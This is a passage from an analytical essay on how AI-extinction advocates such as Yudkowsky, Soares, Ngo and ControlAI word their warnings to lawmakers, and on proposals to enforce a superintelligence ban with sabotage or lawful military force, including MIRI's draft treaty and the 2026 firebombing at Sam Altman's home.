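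Yudkowsky could also have left the sentence out, which Ngo wouldn't count as dishonest. Whether Ngo is right depends on what the audience will believe without the statement. Yudkowsky could have ignored the question about how many people may die, since nothing in his proposal depended on a minimum number of survivors. But if he had left out the nuclear risk, a government might have signed his treaty believing that the allies would back down whenever the other side had nuclear weapons. It would have thought it was agreeing to something much safer than what he had in mind. Even if he had stayed silent because the risk was hard to communicate, the government would have had good reason to feel deceived.

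A commenter who mostly agreed with Ngo objected to adapting one's language at all. If a speaker uses the same language everywhere, other people can learn how to interpret it and extract facts from it. Adapting to each audience makes this harder, even if every version is true. A politician who hears the careful version in a meeting may also find the unguarded one online and wonder which is sincere. This is a good reason not to keep two versions, but Yudkowsky could have used the 57-word version in TIME, on Twitter and on LessWrong.

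Leaving something out becomes harder to defend when the speaker puts a more acceptable worry in its place. Soares, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), gives the example of someone who fears superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) but says only that we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. The statement is true, but by Grice's reasoning, listeners will wrongly assume that the speaker has mentioned what worries them most. Ngo's defence of keeping quiet doesn't cover substituting one worry for another.

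### Speaking bluntly

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks people in AI policy should say what they fear, loudly and often. He argues that listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He wants people to be courageous about what they say without being rude. For example, someone can tell a senator "you don't have to agree with me" and still name the danger plainly.

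His main evidence is the response to the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly.

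Soares also describes a disagreement with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been watered down. Soares, who had advised the drafters to talk explicitly about extinction, concluded that they had been too timid. Politicians treated the bill as ordinary regulation of a new industry, and he thought it looked "fishy" to warn of everyone's death while asking for annual reports. He admits that the episode fits both views, and his friend points out that courage working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

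In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives more reasons for speaking plainly. He argues that people are good at spotting arguments the speaker considers secondary, that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead the public gradually from one worry to the next. He and Yudkowsky don't claim any expertise in politics.

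A commenter under Soares's essay agreed with stating concerns plainly but warned against acting as if they were obvious. Listeners who don't find them obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots, and will feel less free to ask why anyone believes them. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe. Something similar happened when a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum showed the TIME article to four friends outside the field. One friend couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' fears seriously and favoured slowing down. Another found the danger intuitive and supported safeguards, but thought the article was overwrought and its argument skipped steps.

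ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tried blunt speech on a larger scale. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its policy advisor García Martínez describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three publicly supported a campaign statement that acknowledged extinction risk and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had at first told ControlAI that lawmakers would never sign anything so strongly worded. ControlAI (2026) later reported more than 110 supporters in the UK and a success rate of about one in two among the lawmakers it briefed there. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the number of supporters had reached 125 after sixteen months of the campaign, and also credits the campaign with two debates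 in the House of Lords.

ControlAI and Soares are both reporting on their own success. Public signatures are easier to verify than private praise, but the figures don't show how many lawmakers would have signed after a milder pitch. Lawmakers who accept a briefing may also be more open to persuasion than those who don't.

The briefings were also less blunt than ControlAI's phrase "without mincing words" suggests. García Martínez found that if she just said "AI poses an extinction risk", people asked "How so?" and she had to prove it. She therefore began with a 2023 statement by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, and let lawmakers read the list of names. The signatories wanted preventing extinction by AI to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky had put AI above nuclear war, which made readers imagine choosing between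 them. A lawmaker could sign a statement that listed both dangers together without agreeing to accept one to avoid the other.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between Ngo and the advocates of blunt speech. Soares and ControlAI offer evidence that officials will listen to someone who says plainly that X could happen. Ngo was concerned with people who also say that X is worse than Y, and neither the book's endorsements nor the British signatures show how officials respond to that. The White House reporter likewise chose Yudkowsky's bluntest sentence about extinction and did not mention the comparison.

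In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) later called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whether or not its members are selfish. He mainly wanted people to notice this and did not recommend a particular response. But this tendency gives listeners another reason to be suspicious. If a proposal would give the speaker's allies control over the world's computing power, careful phrasing may not reassure people who wonder why those allies want it.

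A speaker who gives something up is easier to believe. In 2023, a commenter on Ngo's post recommended "irrevocably costly signals", such as a founder mortgaging the family home to fund a company. In September 2026, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the warning jolted some members of Congress. That report is better evidence that plain speech works than advocates' own accounts, but the resignation may have persuaded lawmakers as much as the words did.

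Many lawmakers were already worried by then. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Min, describes a congressional roundtable that April where the discussion turned to existential fears. Senator Ted Cruz, whom Soares had quoted in 2025 opposing "artificial roadblocks" to AI, was working on an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune by September 2026. But AI had advanced so much in between that crediting plain speaking with the change would be rash.

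## Proposals that rest on state force

Ngo ends his essay with a partial exception. He thinks discussions of international policy are in some ways more decoupled than discussions of domestic policy or individual morality. People can openly advocate widely supported interventions between states, even ones that rest on violence, but advocating violence by individuals, or by governments against their own citizens, is strongly taboo. He urges readers to keep this taboo and not to conflate advocating lawful force with advocating unlawful force.

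Ngo uses "lawful force" to mean force used by legitimate authorities, which he describes as "Schelling point" authorities. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange a place. Many chose Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to expect it. Similarly, two neighbours who disagree about a fence can both accept a court's ruling because each expects the other, and the rest of the street, to accept it too. If one of them burns the fence down instead, everyone on the street has to think about defending their own fence. Ngo objects to unlawful force because it "undermines our general ability to coordinate to avoid violence", and that objection holds even if the neighbour who burned the fence was right about the dispute.

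The taboo can't cover all government coercion, since anyone who proposes a new criminal law is asking the police to use force against people who break it. Ngo presumably means violence outside the ordinary law.

Examples of the frankness about war that Ngo describes are easy to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war, and notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. These examples show that people tolerate talk of force in foreign policy, but they don't show that people judge each claim in isolation. Anyone who heard "Better dead than Red" could fairly conclude that the speaker wanted a hard line against Moscow. Listeners may infer endorsement just as often in foreign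 policy, but with milder consequences for the speaker.

### Attacks on datacenters as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, like Yudkowsky's TIME article, considers attacks on datacenters. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence first, because the rival's AI would endanger it whether or not the rival kept control. Each would sabotage the other's project, and if all of them know this, none should try to build superintelligence first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

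Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of escalation. States begin with spying, then move on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on datacenters or their power plants, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. They write that at the fourth step "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters", on the grounds that letting one actor risk dominating or destroying the world is a graver danger. They add that such attacks are "likely unnecessary".

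This comparison has the form "X is worse than Y", where Y is an airstrike, but the authors attribute it to unnamed leaders. In an appendix, they ask whether they are advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They answer "No", and compare themselves to people who analysed mutual assured destruction without advocating nuclear war. So even in a version of the paper for experts, they expected to be read as endorsing such attacks and tried to prevent that.

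Their denial is narrower than it seems, because they advise states to improve their ability to attack AI projects with cyberweapons and to make their readiness to do so common knowledge. They also reject a voluntary moratorium partly because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They recommend threatening force and hope nobody will have to use it, which is close to Yudkowsky's position on airstrikes.

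Critics could respond to this as a strategy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that Hendrycks and colleagues present physical attacks as a last resort, but objects that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable.

On LessWrong, a commenter who works in Washington policy welcomed the paper's explicit discussion of missile strikes. National security officials had already said they might answer some cyberattacks with physical force, and the commenter couldn't see why people in AI policy avoided the subject. Another participant explained that people in AI policy feared a gaffe. They had seen people make fun of Yudkowsky, and some had argued that his mention of airstrikes was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. The first commenter replied that in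 Washington, the gaffe would be to call something a major national security threat and then rule out military force.

A third participant thought that the two proposals were similar in outline, but that Yudkowsky could have done much more for security specialists. He hadn't set out a ladder of escalation or explained how countries would reach an agreement, trace the chips or detect cheating. (He did call for tracking every GPU sold, but didn't say how.) His argument also started from first principles, but most officials needed concrete evidence or expert opinion. Like some of the article's first readers, this participant thought Yudkowsky was too confident of doom.

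The exchange supports Ngo's view that norms differ between settings, but it can't show how much the wording mattered. A former head of Google co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which came out two years after Yudkowsky's article and addressed specialists instead of a magazine's readers. The proposals also differ, since Hendrycks and colleagues mostly predict what rival states will do out of self-interest, whereas Yudkowsky asked governments to give up their own most advanced AI projects and accept some risk of nuclear war to stop everyone else's. A better test would be to show officials the same proposal under different names and in different words.

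### Yudkowsky's defence of lawful force

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the hotel of the accused, a Texas man, to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have helped him. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court scheduled his preliminary hearing in July and heard more about his mental health.

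Yudkowsky responded to the attack within days with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). One commenter on the essay suggested that the attacker had wanted to show how strongly he believed that AI companies were harmful. Another replied that, according to the criminal complaint, the attacker had explicitly said so. The second commenter had also heard that two activist groups, Stop AI and Pause AI, had rejected the attacker because he was openly interested in violence.

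Yudkowsky begins with P. J. O'Rourke's joke that all taxes depend on holding a gun to somebody's head. He accepts that laws rest on force, but thinks good states make their force predictable and avoidable. It comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn, so a person can avoid being shot by paying taxes. Such laws can still be unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two thirds of a harvest, but the peasant at least knows how to avoid violence. He wants Altman to fear only this kind of force, under a law that forbids everyone from building superintelligence.

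He also argues that individual violence could not prevent extinction. A ban has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in other countries too. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the lab down, Google would replace him, and if one company collapsed, others would buy its chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly rather than save 5% of humanity. Violence would also lose the movement public sympathy.

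A commenter thought this undervalued local efforts, because even a few months' delay might leave time for legislation or research. Another replied that some local efforts help build a coalition for global action, but political violence makes that harder. The evidence on public sympathy is weaker than Yudkowsky's "statistics show" implies. A commenter who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protests probably don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but found no good direct evidence on movements that mix the two.

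Yudkowsky calls such violence very bad but argues against it mainly by saying it wouldn't work, because he expects moral appeals to leave some people unconvinced. That makes sense for a reader who is considering violence. Other readers asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it worked. According to a commenter, Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't said that, and pointed to an earlier essay on why ends don't justify means among humans. The commenter thought a long argument that terrorism wouldn't work, instead of a plain statement that it was wrong, made people uneasy. The trust experiments by Everett and colleagues suggest the same, since participants trusted the person who rejected a killing as wrong even if it had good consequences. Yudkowsky could have added "and it would be wrong even if it worked" without weakening his argument.

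### Plain threats and misquotation

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why he mentioned airstrikes in 2023. Some treaties go unenforced, and he wanted to make clear that the one he proposed would be enforced. If he had left enforcement out, he says, critics would have said he hadn't realised that someone might have to enforce the treaty. His main reason is that countries can only avoid force if they know what would trigger it. If North Korea built an unmonitored datacenter with stolen chips, he would want diplomats to say that the datacenter terrified the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down.

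As a historical warning, he cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic messages himself and thought them conciliatory. A commenter corrected him, saying that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was convinced that the British were bluffing and had the London embassy supply translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If that is right, plainer wording might not have helped, because Hitler doubted that Britain would act. A country that thought the United States and China were bluffing about a datacenter would be just as hard to warn.

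Yudkowsky also complains that opponents quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he never used. TIME gave him one day to write the article, but he thought "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" made it clear, even out of context, that he meant states enforcing a ban and not "some guy with a truck bomb". An airstrike is a bombing, but he has a point, because the shorter phrase leaves out who would do it and under what conditions, and so could describe either a crime or the enforcement of a treaty.

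He calls "nuking datacenters" a fabrication too. A commenter traced the idea to a February 2023 podcast in which Yudkowsky imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster. He later withdrew the example and apologised for it. The phrase misrepresents his proposal, but some people who repeat it may be misremembering something he did say.

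### How the draft treaty words its threat

MIRI has since drafted a treaty that supplies much of what the LessWrong participant found missing from the TIME article. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and to monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If the treaty's council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty, so an official need not share Yudkowsky's near certainty to support it.

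Their overview is vaguer about force than he was. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions, after which countries "could escalate to other means at their disposal". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says more directly that, if other methods are ineffective, states have a right to conduct "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing superintelligence. *Article XII*, a draft on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls these operations "Protective Actions". It requires credible evidence of a violation, and the actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, a country can formally complain that another has misused them, and the accused country must respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

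"Protective Actions" is the sort of euphemism that Yudkowsky, citing Orwell, objected to in 2023, because a reader can miss that it refers to a missile strike. But the conditions make it much clearer than "rogue datacenter" did when a government should expect one. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the treaty, describes it as a defensive military coalition, a category that security officials already know, and compares it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

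### Whether such force would be lawful, legitimate or effective

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum knew of no treaty that authorised force against a country outside it, unless that country had attacked first. The commenter did not count Israel's airstrike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, because it broke international law and no treaty had authorised it, but thought Israel was right to carry it out. MIRI's Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, and states that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so other countries would have to accept a much broader reading.

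Yudkowsky's account of lawful force emphasises that people can predict and avoid it, while Ngo's requires an authority that others recognise. A critic on the same forum imagined that Uganda was building an AI to find a cure for a disease, and that other countries threatened to bomb it under a treaty it had never signed. Uganda could predict the strike and still deny that those countries had any right to carry it out. Wide membership would help give a treaty legitimacy, but a treaty between a few powerful states could be clear about its threats and still lack legitimacy.

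Legality and legitimacy can also differ within a country. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agreed that predictable punishment was better than vigilantism, but denied that only states could provide it. In the commenter's example, Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because it upheld norms that the king was violating, not because Parliament was already part of the state. A Russian commenter described the reverse problem, laws so broad that everyone breaks them and nobody can avoid punishment by obeying. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state", which excludes the Russian case. Ngo's idea of a Schelling point explains the English case better. Many people already recognised Parliament, which a lone attacker can't claim, but many others still recognised the king, and the country fought a civil war over which to obey.

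Even a legitimate threat may fail against a nuclear power. The critic who gave the Uganda example also asked what would happen if China threatened to bomb US datacenters unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. The critic put the chance of compliance below 1%, because giving in would invite further ultimatums, and expected the United States to speed up its AI research and hide its datacenters instead. A treaty would change little if a nuclear-armed country stayed outside it.

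Someone replied that Yudkowsky was only describing how to enforce a treaty, and that people were reading too much into it. His North Korean example is a more substantial answer. He thinks North Korea would probably not retaliate with nuclear weapons, because it knows how badly that would end. This is plausible when the United States and China act together against a much weaker country, but it wouldn't reassure anyone if either of those two were outside the treaty. The draft treaty avoids this problem by making both countries founding members, though Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.
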